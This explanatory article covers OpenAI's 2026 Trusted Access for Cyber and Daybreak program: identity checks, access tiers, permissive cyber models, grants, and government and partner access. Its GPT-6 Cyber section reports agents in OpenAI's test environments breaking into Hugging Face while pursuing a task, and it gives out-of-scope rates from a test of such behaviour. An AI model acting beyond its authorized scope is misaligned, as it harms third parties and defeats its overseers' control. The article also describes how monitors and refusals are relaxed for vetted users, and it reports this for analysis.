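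A commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* argued that "the more durable question" is whether a computer network can be made to expose what an attacker does inside it. Such detection doesn't help OpenAI decide whom to admit, but defenders will need it however carefully OpenAI checks its members, because attackers can use other companies' models.

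In some cases, a member could prove authorization more directly before testing begins, by showing that they control a web domain or uploading a client's signed permission. The standard checklist for individuals includes no such step. Organizations had to describe their intended work and promise to stay within it, which gives OpenAI grounds to end their access if they break the promise. But OpenAI still can't tell from this, when a request comes in, whether the owner of the target system has agreed.

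### Privacy objections

Some users objected to giving an outside company their identity documents. OpenAI had introduced such checks before the program existed. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* dates the announcement of document-based verification to April 2025. In February 2026, a contributor to *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a forum thread about those earlier checks, shared an essay that accused OpenAI and Persona of building an "identity surveillance machine" with the US government. A forum repost is weak evidence for such a serious accusation, and it does not show that anyone misused a Trusted Access applicant's documents.

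The objection holds even if that accusation is false. Applicants had to trust Persona with a government ID and images from their camera, and OpenAI with the result. Many of them did sensitive work, and a stolen list of verified security researchers would be valuable to the attackers they defend against. Those who declined could still use ChatGPT, but with the standard refusals.

Members also let OpenAI see their work. A researcher's requests may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and an outsider who obtained them could exploit it. Trusted access did not include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests and answers. In April OpenAI warned that it might restrict the use of its permissive models with Zero Data Retention, because it would be less able to see what people were doing. Advanced Account Security keeps members' conversations out of model training,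 but OpenAI can still store them.

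## What did each tier allow?

In April 2026, people outside the program used OpenAI's existing models with standard safeguards. Approved members used the same models with fewer interruptions, which OpenAI said should help with security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research. Members in the highest tiers could also use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

A monitor outside the model can block or reroute a request, or the model itself can refuse it. As OpenAI described the program in later months, ordinary approval relaxed the monitor but did not change the model's training, so the model could still refuse a member's request that had passed the monitor. OpenAI built GPT-5.4-Cyber to reduce those refusals.

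OpenAI did not say how many tiers there were. The plurals in its April post suggest at least two levels above the basic one, but the only benefit it described was access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. If a middle tier existed without that model, nobody outside the program could tell what it offered.

The criteria for moving up were just as unclear. OpenAI said the higher tiers were for users "willing to work with OpenAI to authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders", but did not say what proof it would accept, such as whether a freelance tester should send a client contract, a list of past discoveries or a letter from an employer.

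### GPT-5.4-Cyber

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer of the requests that security workers make. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change how a model behaves without the cost of building a new one.

OpenAI described this as lowering the boundary for "legitimate" work, but an impostor admitted to the top tier would have had the same permissive model as everyone else in it.

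OpenAI named only one new ability, binary reverse engineering. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of instructions for the machine. Companies often sell only the binary. Reverse engineering means working out from those instructions what the program does. This is slow because the compiler usually discards the names and comments that made the source code readable.

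Suppose a hospital owns a patient monitor whose manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can supply the source code. Before connecting the monitor to the network, a security engineer wants to check its software for a hidden maintenance password. The engineer could give the binary to the model, which might find the login code and explain that it accepts a fixed password as well as the user's own. The hospital could then keep the monitor off the network. An attacker with the same explanation would have a way into every monitor of that type.

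SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) listed reverse engineering among the abilities that the standard GPT-5.4 lacked. On 7 May, OpenAI extended it beyond the top tier, letting users with ordinary approval do it with GPT-5.5 under looser classifiers. In June, OpenAI grouped reverse engineering with the higher-risk work that might call for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

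So OpenAI had not settled where reverse engineering belonged. The May wording also suggests that the general model already had much of the skill by then and that the classifiers had been interfering with its use. It doesn't show that the same was true of GPT-5.4, since GPT-5.5 was newer and stronger.

### One flaw, three levels of access

The sample answers in OpenAI's May post show most clearly what each tier allowed in practice. They come from GPT-5.5, one model generation after April's GPT-5.4-Cyber, so they illustrate the program's design rather than the answers the earlier model would have given.

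OpenAI used two requests about React2Shell, the React flaw that MacPherson had studied and that the React team had described publicly in December 2025. The first was for a proof-of-concept exploit with written documentation. The second was for the model to try that exploit on a live server at a given address and return a line of basic system information.

| Request | GPT-5.5 (default) | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
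|---|---|---|---|
| Write and document a proof of concept | The system flagged the chat, or the model declined and offered safer help | Wrote it, along with a practice server to run it on | OpenAI gave no example |
| Try it on a live server | OpenAI gave no example | Declined, and offered to help check and update the user's own systems | Built the test and reported breaking into a test service |

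The default model's safer help included rules for searching logs for signs of an attack and a tool for checking which software version a server runs. A defender could use these to find servers that need the update. They would be less useful for checking that the update had worked, because the most direct test is to attack a server before and after the update. The model with trusted access supplied what that test requires and offered to add a repaired version of the practice server for comparison.

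The second and third levels differed in which targets they allowed. GPT-5.5 with trusted access would write the exploit and run it on a practice server, but it would not aim the same code at a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber would prepare to do so. In OpenAI's example, the user asked for a test on a live server, and the model reported that it had checked the attack locally, against the practice version. The example shows that the model would build a live attack, but it doesn't clearly show one taking place.

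The second request also contained no evidence that the user owned the server or had permission to test it, so it could have come from an intruder. GPT-5.5-Cyber's reply did not include a question about ownership or permission. At this level, OpenAI relied on stronger verification, monitoring for misuse and an agreed scope of use, all outside the conversation.

OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. A team that rarely met refusals therefore had little to gain from it. OpenAI advised moving to it only if authorized work was still being refused.

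### Limits that came with approval

Members at every level could work only on systems they owned, operated or had explicit permission to test, and they had to accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy. As OpenAI summarized it in June, the policy forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond the authorization given. For example, a tester hired to examine only a company's website would break the policy by moving on to its payroll server.

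Access was also for internal use only. A member could not resell it, build it into a product or pass customers' requests through it. OpenAI had vetted its members but not their customers, so a security company that offered the model through a public chat window would have let strangers use it with looser safeguards.

This rule is awkward for consultants, who test other people's systems for a living. OpenAI let members test a system they didn't own if the owner had agreed. But in its onboarding guide for companies, OpenAI defined internal use as a team's own authorized work and excluded "externally offered security services". Penetration testing for a paying client therefore seems to be both allowed and excluded.

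OpenAI sent companies with customer-facing work to its partner program. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, by August OpenAI was allowing companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to use the models in security products, managed services and work with customers. A two-person consultancy without a partner agreement would have had to ask OpenAI which rule applied.

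OpenAI warned on its November troubleshooting page that approved members could still see system messages that block, slow or reroute a request, and that the model could still decline to answer. It gave ambiguity as one possible cause, so a member with a legitimate purpose could be stopped for describing it unclearly.

The warning doesn't fit well with OpenAI's announcement on 10 August that Daybreak Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level ones. Either OpenAI put some of them back or the August wording was too strong. The November version is the safer guide, because OpenAI wrote it for people who were already running into the blocks.

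By late November, members also had to turn on the looser safeguards. A company's administrator enabled them for particular employees or projects, and users of the Codex app then had to turn on a setting that was off by default. With some earlier models, API requests had received the highest tier available to them by default. Starting with the GPT-6.1 Terra model, OpenAI reversed this, and requests got standard safeguards unless the developer specified Daybreak. An employee who used the same account for security testing and ordinary programming would no longer accidentally do both with looser safeguards.

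### Why OpenAI wanted to see the work

Because OpenAI had relaxed some of its automatic blocking for members, it needed a record of what they did. Suppose an approved tester asks for help scanning a company's network, then writing an exploit for what the scan found, then copying files out. Each request could be part of an authorized test. If the company later complains that it never agreed to one, OpenAI could use the stored requests to see what the tester did and whether other companies were affected.

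OpenAI would not have that record under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which is why it warned in April about using permissive models that way. It gave the same warning about third-party platforms, where it might know less about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request. For example, a cloud company that resells OpenAI's models has its own customer accounts, and OpenAI may not be able to link a request made there to a person it has verified.

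By November, OpenAI let members request ZDR separately. For GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, projects using ZDR generally also needed Private Safety Processing. The name suggests a way to check requests for misuse without storing them in the usual way, but OpenAI did not explain in the guide how it works.

Approved customers could also use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, where OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol for the Blue tier and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. By then, both models were a generation behind those on OpenAI's own service. The gap may reflect the caution OpenAI had expressed in April, or just the usual delay in bringing models to another company's platform.

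These restrictions are hardest on defenders who do the most sensitive work. A bank examining an unpatched flaw in its payment system has good reason to want no supplier to keep a copy of its questions. But attackers would want to steal the bank's OpenAI account, which gives OpenAI good reason to keep a copy. Automated checks that leave no lasting record could satisfy both the bank and OpenAI, if they work well enough to replace later human review.

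### How Trusted Access became Daybreak

The Daybreak suite, which absorbed Trusted Access for Cyber in May, combined OpenAI's models with Codex and with Codex Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and proposes repairs. In June, OpenAI called the program the "governance model" for Daybreak, meaning the rules on who could use which models and for what. By November, OpenAI was calling the program "Daybreak Access". Someone approved for Daybreak Blue that month had joined the same program as someone approved for Trusted Access in April.

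In June there were still three levels of access: GPT-5.5 by default, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that month, and CyberMaterial reported that it was available only to about 30 companies in the partner program.

On 10 August OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue, which took the place of ordinary approval, and Daybreak Red, which offered the specialized models. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. The new model refused less, as its predecessor had, but it also had extra training in finding unknown flaws and in combining several flaws into one attack.

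| Model | Released | First offered to | What OpenAI trained it for | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Vetted vendors, organizations and researchers | Fewer refusals; reverse engineering | Not in OpenAI's access table |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Mainly fewer refusals | Existing users only; leaves the API on 1 February 2027 |
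| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Daybreak Red customers | Fewer refusals; finding and exploiting flaws | All Red organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Selected Red customers | Finding and confirming flaws while staying within scope | Red organizations with separate approval |

Blue barely increased access to the most aggressive work. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2.0% with Blue and 1.5% without it. Blue relaxed the monitor, but the model still declined nearly all of those requests.

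One of OpenAI's August examples shows how much more the top tier had come to allow. The request was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and reads a browser's stored cookies. Cookies keep people signed in to websites, so thieves use tools like this to take over accounts. Penetration testers may build one to show a client what a thief could do from a single infected laptop. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request with or without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

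In May, OpenAI had said that its safeguards would still block approved members from activities including credential theft, the stealing of logins. The August example is consistent with that only if "theft" means taking logins without the laptop owner's consent. A tester and a thief may need the same program, so by August OpenAI was trusting Red members with tools that it could not make safe by design.

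### GPT-6 Cyber and the problem of scope

OpenAI's rule about authorized systems was at first meant for people, but an incident in July showed that models could break it too. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) recounts that agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. No customer had asked for the attack. A verified defender with honest intentions could face a similar problem if a model broke into someone else's server to finish an authorized test more quickly.

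In August OpenAI mostly dealt with this by advising members to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems and actions were allowed, and use a Codex review feature that can block risky steps before the model takes them. It later trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released on 5 November, to stay "within the scope that researchers set". Riley reported that in a test full of tempting but forbidden targets, the model went out of scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

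This protects third parties if an honest member's model goes beyond the authorized scope. It protects them much less from a dishonest member, who can describe the victim's network as in scope.

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber more tightly than access to any other model in the program. A company approved for Red needed a second approval to use this model, in addition to the restriction on network addresses. Riley reported that OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers "over the coming weeks". In late November, OpenAI's help page still listed the second approval as a requirement.

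At the same time, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer, so until November being in the tier did not guarantee access to its main model. OpenAI also announced a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

### What Blue no longer includes

In April, approved users got fewer refusals on OpenAI's existing models, and OpenAI published no exceptions. By late November, the effect of approval depended on the model. The table below condenses the one OpenAI published then. Sol, Luna, Terra and Astra are general-purpose OpenAI models.

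| Model | Not approved, or Daybreak off | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
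| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The exception lets employees with Blue access get fewer refusals on the three models in that row if OpenAI has approved their company for Red. A large bank could therefore give most of its security staff access to Astra with fewer refusals and keep the specialized attack models for a few. The exception does not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where fewer refusals require Red itself to be switched on for the request.

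Astra's abilities are the most likely reason for the change. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI says a Critical model with suitable tools can find new flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating, which required stronger safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not make all of Astra's cybersecurity abilities equally accessible at release.

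Giving a less restricted version to everyone who had passed an identity check would have weakened those safeguards. This explains OpenAI's treatment of Astra better than its treatment of GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.1 Terra, because its access pages give no reason for treating those models the same way as Astra.

OpenAI may not have intended the gap to last. Earlier in November, it wrote that it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers. Riley reported on 5 November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organizations and to individual researchers. The late-November table listed fewer refusals on Astra only within Red-approved companies. The access Riley described may have kept standard safeguards, or it may have gone to a selected group that the public table left out.

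A Blue member outside such a company had to choose between GPT-6.2 Sol with standard safeguards and an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, that refused less. The choice hardly mattered for many jobs, because OpenAI listed threat modeling, secure code review and patching as suitable for the standard models. A developer checking their own program could therefore use GPT-6.2 Sol. Someone analyzing malware or checking whether a flaw was exploitable was more likely to need an older model.

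Individuals had the fewest options. In August, OpenAI said both Blue and Red were open to approved individuals. By November, it accepted applications for Red only from businesses and other organizations, though it said some individuals might have access as an exception. An independent researcher could still verify their identity, buy a security key and get into Blue, but could not apply for fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

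## Who qualified, and who received the $10 million in credits?

In April 2026, OpenAI made separate decisions about which individuals to verify, which organizations to admit to the program, and which teams to support with API credits. Passing the identity check brought no funding. That month, OpenAI named 17 participating companies and four recipients of credits, and no company was on both lists.

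### Rules that OpenAI published later

In its April announcement, OpenAI said little about who could join beyond the identity check. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an OpenAI action plan from the same month, added that tiers would depend on "trust, mission need, and defensive impact" and would range from ordinary users who wanted to secure their own code to organizations able to protect many others.

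OpenAI's June help page listed no age, paid-plan or regional requirements. By November, individuals had to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live somewhere the program was available. OpenAI may have enforced some of these rules before publishing them, so an applicant could have been rejected in April for failing to meet a requirement that was not yet public.

Companies faced different requirements. By late November any employee could start a company's application, but an administrator had to approve and submit it. One approval covered both the API and the company's ChatGPT and Codex workspace. OpenAI warned that buying its products or signing a commercial contract did not guarantee access.

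| Applicant | What OpenAI had published in April 2026 | What it had published by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Identity check; could express interest in higher tiers | Age, plan, region and security-key rules; could apply only for Blue |
| Company defending itself | Request to OpenAI; could express interest in higher tiers | Application submitted by an administrator; Blue or Red |
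| Government body | No separate route | Its own application form; US bodies promised Blue once verified |
| Security firm working for clients | No separate route | Partner program |

### The 17 companies

Eight of the companies OpenAI named on 16 April are banks or asset managers: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler sell security products or services. Cisco, NVIDIA and Oracle are larger technology companies with broader businesses.

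All 17 are American, and none is a hospital, a utility or a nonprofit. This contrasts with the rest of OpenAI's post, which praised the variety of defenders and mentioned public institutions, nonprofits and small teams. But it fits the action plan, in which OpenAI said it would start with finance among the key sectors and give priority to companies whose work protects "thousands or millions of downstream users". A flaw that Cloudflare repairs in its own network could protect a very large number of websites. The argument for starting with big banks is that criminals attack them constantly and a successful attack could spread through the financial system. But they already have large security teams, so they were probably not the defenders who most needed help.

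OpenAI wrote that the companies had "signed up to support these efforts", which could mean anything from using the models daily to endorsing the idea. Elsewhere in the post it described them as defenders "joining this program", so they were probably members, though not necessarily with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios reported the following week that most companies with access to OpenAI's model or to Mythos were using them to look for flaws in their own systems. So some companies had OpenAI's model by then, but Axios did not name them.

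Semgrep (2026), a code-security company that received a grant, wrote that a "coalition" of enterprises "backed" the program, but OpenAI did not report any financial contribution from the banks.

### The $10 million

OpenAI made its $10 million commitment on 5 February, through the Cybersecurity Grant Program it had started in 2023. In April it named the first recipients and repeated the commitment, without adding another $10 million.

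Several accounts made the money or the program look new. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, reported on 17 April that OpenAI had launched Trusted Access and committed the credits at the same time. Semgrep also dated the program's announcement to that week. Gooding (2026), in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*, called the grants "a new initiative". Readers who total OpenAI's spending from these reports and the February ones could easily count the same credits twice.

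The first recipients were:

- **Socket and Semgrep**, which work on the software supply chain, meaning the outside code that developers build into their own programs.
- **Calif and Trail of Bits**, which combine AI models with human experts in finding vulnerabilities.

In both months, OpenAI looked for teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting credits, since a team that has already reported and repaired hundreds of flaws will probably know how to use a better tool. It also favors established specialists, although a volunteer who maintains a popular library alone may have the greatest need and no record of security research. OpenAI separately offered such maintainers free security scanning, which it said had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April.

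Neither OpenAI nor the two recipients that wrote about their grants gave an amount. OpenAI was still inviting applications, so it presumably kept much of the $10 million for later, which would leave the four companies an average of less than $2.5 million each. OpenAI had asked that projects in the original program be licensed or distributed for "maximal public benefit". It did not repeat that condition in its 2026 announcements, and it didn't say whether the four companies had to share what they built.

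There are no published results from the grants either, although two recipients reported figures for their existing products. Gooding described how Socket uses OpenAI's models to examine every new package on the main public registries, where developers download shared code. The system, which Socket had before OpenAI announced the grant, identified a malicious package used in an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library, within six minutes of the package's publication. Semgrep reported that users agreed with 95% of its product's decisions about which security findings mattered, across more than six million findings. It described the new models' contribution as still to come.

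Socket received access to more permissive models along with its credits, so a company could benefit from both the grant and Trusted Access. It is less clear how the two fitted together. Socket and Semgrep both planned to use the stronger models to improve products they sell, but by June OpenAI's rules prohibited ordinary members from building trusted access into a product. The recipients may have had separate terms, or they may have used the permissive models only for internal research.

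### From the same queue to special terms for governments

At launch, Axios reported that OpenAI would use its own governance and safety reviews to decide whether US government agencies got access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Agencies still faced the same vetting as companies at the time of the Washington demonstration a week later. OpenAI was also working with state governments to get them access.

The vetting questions suit companies better than government agencies, which, for example, usually have to buy software through official purchasing rules. Using the same vetting for everyone still has the advantage that a government department cannot skip the questions a bank has to answer.

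OpenAI changed the arrangement in September, when its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing. The agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, and OpenAI extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. Every government body that OpenAI verified would get Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price, and could request Red at full price.

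So for the lower tier, OpenAI now mainly had to check that an applicant really was part of a government, which is much easier to establish than an individual's good intentions. A dishonest employee or a stolen account was still a risk, and small local governments are not known for strong security. OpenAI presumably judged that Blue's limits made the risk acceptable.

Under the discount, OpenAI waived its usual license fee of $15 per user per month, but each agency had to place and fund its own order. The agreement covers a public workforce of about 23 million people. That figure includes everyone whose employer could buy OpenAI's products under the offer, even teachers and tax clerks whose jobs don't involve analyzing malware, so it is not a measure of Daybreak's reach.

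### Allies and NATO

OpenAI had said in its action plan that it would extend trusted access to "democratic allies and partners" over time. In May, Tech Brew reported that the European Commission had welcomed OpenAI's early decision to give European partners access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, then the company's newest permissive model.

On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to defend civilian infrastructure. It arranged the access through Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ukraine's national incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems, energy and telecommunications. The offer was limited to civilian infrastructure, although in a country at war the same telecommunications network may carry both hospital calls and military traffic.

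By November, NATO's own institutions also had access, through the agency that runs the alliance's communications and computer systems. That access covers NATO's core bodies but does not automatically extend to its member states. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) lists national agencies in France, Germany and Poland separately. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also using models from OpenAI and other companies to examine software that EU institutions rely on.

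NATO does not seem to have committed to OpenAI permanently. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, said that studying its use of the models would help it "evaluate competing solutions" and decide what to buy. OpenAI did not say whether NATO had access to Blue, Red or both.

### Security firms with clients

Most organizations hire outside firms for some of their security work, such as a consultancy to test their systems or a managed security provider to monitor their networks day and night. In its first months, Trusted Access had no published way for these firms to use the less restricted models on behalf of clients.

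The partner program opened that route, starting in June with companies including Accenture, Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a larger version on 10 August and named 16 participants. These include the accounting and consulting firms EY, KPMG and PwC, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* described all 16 as cybersecurity vendors. Five of the 16 were also on April's list of companies: Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SpecterOps.

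Under this arrangement, only the partner has access to the model. Suppose a hospital hires an approved consultancy to test its network. The two agree on which systems the test will cover, the consultancy's staff use the model, and the hospital receives their findings and advice without having to apply to OpenAI. Partners could use Blue or Red depending on the work. OpenAI said that safeguards "can include" identity checks, a defined scope, logging and human oversight, but it did not promise all of them for every engagement.

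This is probably the quickest way to reach many organizations, because a single approved firm may serve thousands. OpenAI then depends on the partner to check that a client owns the systems it wants tested. Large consultancies routinely make this check and have reputations to protect.

Small consultancies gained less from the program, which OpenAI called a "controlled rollout." A two-person firm could apply, but OpenAI warned that expressing interest did not guarantee a place. The published names were nearly all large companies, and OpenAI did not publish what a smaller firm would need to show. Small firms without access were meanwhile at a disadvantage to larger competitors that could offer it to clients as part of their services.

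### Who was still outside

Independent researchers still could not apply for Red in November. The action plan's reasoning may explain why. If tiers depend partly on how many people a defender protects, a lone researcher will usually rank below a company. But one person can find a flaw in software that millions use, as MacPherson did with React. For that kind of work, a researcher's past findings would be a better criterion than the size of their employer.

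People in unsupported regions could not get even Blue. OpenAI wrote in November that Daybreak "isn't available in every region" and that it might add more, but didn't list the regions on that page. It said it could not approve the affected accounts under its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. This may mean that Persona cannot reliably check some countries' documents, or that OpenAI considers certain places too risky. Either way, honest defenders there can do nothing about it, while attackers in the same region can use stolen documents from elsewhere.

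Small utilities and local governments could apply like any other organization, but many had nobody who could use the models. OpenAI acknowledged in its April action plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lacked the capacity to operate the models directly. It planned to reach these organizations through intermediaries, such as managed security providers and programs supported by CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defense agency. At the Washington event, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had used local water utilities as an example of who would benefit from the company's approach.

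OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help after attacks on US water systems. On 3 September, five months after that plan, it committed $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. Water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers would have priority. OpenAI started in the United States and said it intended to expand to partner countries within weeks.

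Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* described the commitment as credit against OpenAI's own products rather than cash. OpenAI was less consistent in its announcement, where it first described the sum as covering subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, but later as "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access". Either way, most of the value is probably use of OpenAI's models, which costs OpenAI less to provide than it charges. The same was true of the $10 million in API credits.

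OpenAI wanted defenders to use the $1 billion subsidy within six months, or about $167 million a month. At that rate, the $10 million it committed in February would last less than two days. Divided among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved by September, the subsidy would come to $500,000 each. Many of those were security companies, defense organizations or police forces rather than small utilities. To meet its target, OpenAI would have to sign up many more organizations or find some that could use the models very heavily, which a town water company with one IT employee is unlikely to do.

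Training may therefore matter more than credits. OpenAI began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides security help to thousands of US public bodies, including schools and public hospitals. The pilot would give an initial group access, guided training and direct assistance, though OpenAI didn't say how large the group was. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* pointed out that many of these organizations also need more staff who understand the physical equipment they protect. For example, a model can suggest a repair to the software that controls a pump, but someone has to know whether the pump is safe to restart.

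OpenAI warned on its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that expressing interest might not lead to funding or access to a model. It does not appear to have published how many organizations have received the subsidy or how much of the billion they have used. OpenAI did report that utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together serve more than half the US population, had attended a meeting that week. Help Net Security noted that this figure measures attendance. It is also unclear whether the half-price offer to governments, announced a week later, counts toward the billion.

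OpenAI had its own reasons to be generous at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) connected the announcement with the criticism OpenAI had faced since its agent broke into Hugging Face in July. A subsidy can also turn small organizations into paying customers when it ends, and OpenAI did not say what a utility that had come to depend on Daybreak would pay after the six months.

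## Why verify many users instead of choosing a few?

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that could help attackers as well as defenders, and both wanted defenders to benefit first. Anthropic picked about 50 organizations. OpenAI said it wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify, and that it should not choose among them.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI based its April plan on three principles. The first, "democratized access", meant making defensive tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. The second, "iterative deployment", meant releasing models carefully, learning how people used them and got around the safeguards, and adjusting. The third, "ecosystem resilience", covered grants, help for open-source projects, and tools that find and repair flaws.

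The case for the first principle starts from the claim that a model's risk depends on who uses it and for what purpose, as well as on its abilities. A model that can write exploits is less dangerous when used by a tester OpenAI can identify than by an anonymous stranger, so OpenAI could relax the safeguards for the tester but not for the stranger.

OpenAI also argued that the danger had no clear starting point, because people were already getting stronger results from existing models by building better software around them and giving them more computing time. If so, holding back just the newest model would address only part of the risk.

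OpenAI concluded from this that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The point about practicality is easy to accept, since nobody at an AI company could sensibly rank every hospital, bank and software maintainer in the world. As for whether it would be appropriate, Axios quoted Fouad Matin, who researches cybersecurity at OpenAI, as objecting to anyone "picking winners and losers" in the field. A company that hand-picks defenders also gives them an advantage over their competitors. OpenAI instead used the identity check and published criteria, which in principle treat a bank and a two-person firm alike.

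### Anthropic's reasons for a short list

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many news reports said "about 40", probably leaving out the named partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, ten times what OpenAI had promised in February.

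Anthropic kept its list short mainly because of what the model could do. It wrote that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

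Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release models of that strength once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would try those safeguards first on a less risky model.

A good argument for a short list is that the benefits can reach far beyond those with access. The partners' systems make up a large part of what attackers try to break into, and when the Linux maintainers repair a flaw, the fix can reach millions of people who have never used Mythos.

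### Different models, different policies

Mythos Preview was a new general-purpose model that Anthropic had not released in any form, while GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model OpenAI already offered. OpenAI's April post includes no test scores for GPT-5.4-Cyber, so readers could not tell how close it came to Mythos. If Mythos was much better at breaking into systems, Anthropic could have been right to restrict it even if OpenAI was right to open its program to thousands of defenders.

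Most of those thousands were to get OpenAI's existing models with fewer refusals. Anthropic had a similar plan, which it mentioned only in a footnote. Security professionals whose work triggered the safeguards on its next Opus model would be able to apply to a Cyber Verification Program. It makes more sense to compare that program with ordinary trusted access, and Mythos with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which also went first to a limited group.

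Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's expansion with Anthropic's "more cautious stance". The two companies did differ in how many people they hoped to reach soon, but Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were among both Anthropic's named partners and OpenAI's first 17 companies.

### OpenAI was choosing too

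OpenAI still had to decide who would get access first. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists the priority groups in OpenAI's April action plan, which included major cybersecurity platforms, the largest cloud companies and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had picked much the same kinds of organization. OpenAI also kept the right to end a company's access at its sole discretion, and it turned down individuals without telling them why.

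OpenAI's answer was that a small first group was only a stage in the release. It wrote on 16 April that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Starting small is a reasonable way to release a risky model, because a fault in the safeguards does less damage among 50 users than among 5,000. The group did widen in some cases, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which reached every organization in the Red tier within three months.

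But OpenAI then started with a small group for GPT-6 Cyber, as it had for GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. If each new model goes first to the same kind of customer, everyone else may always be a model behind, a delay that matters to defenders facing attackers with up-to-date tools.

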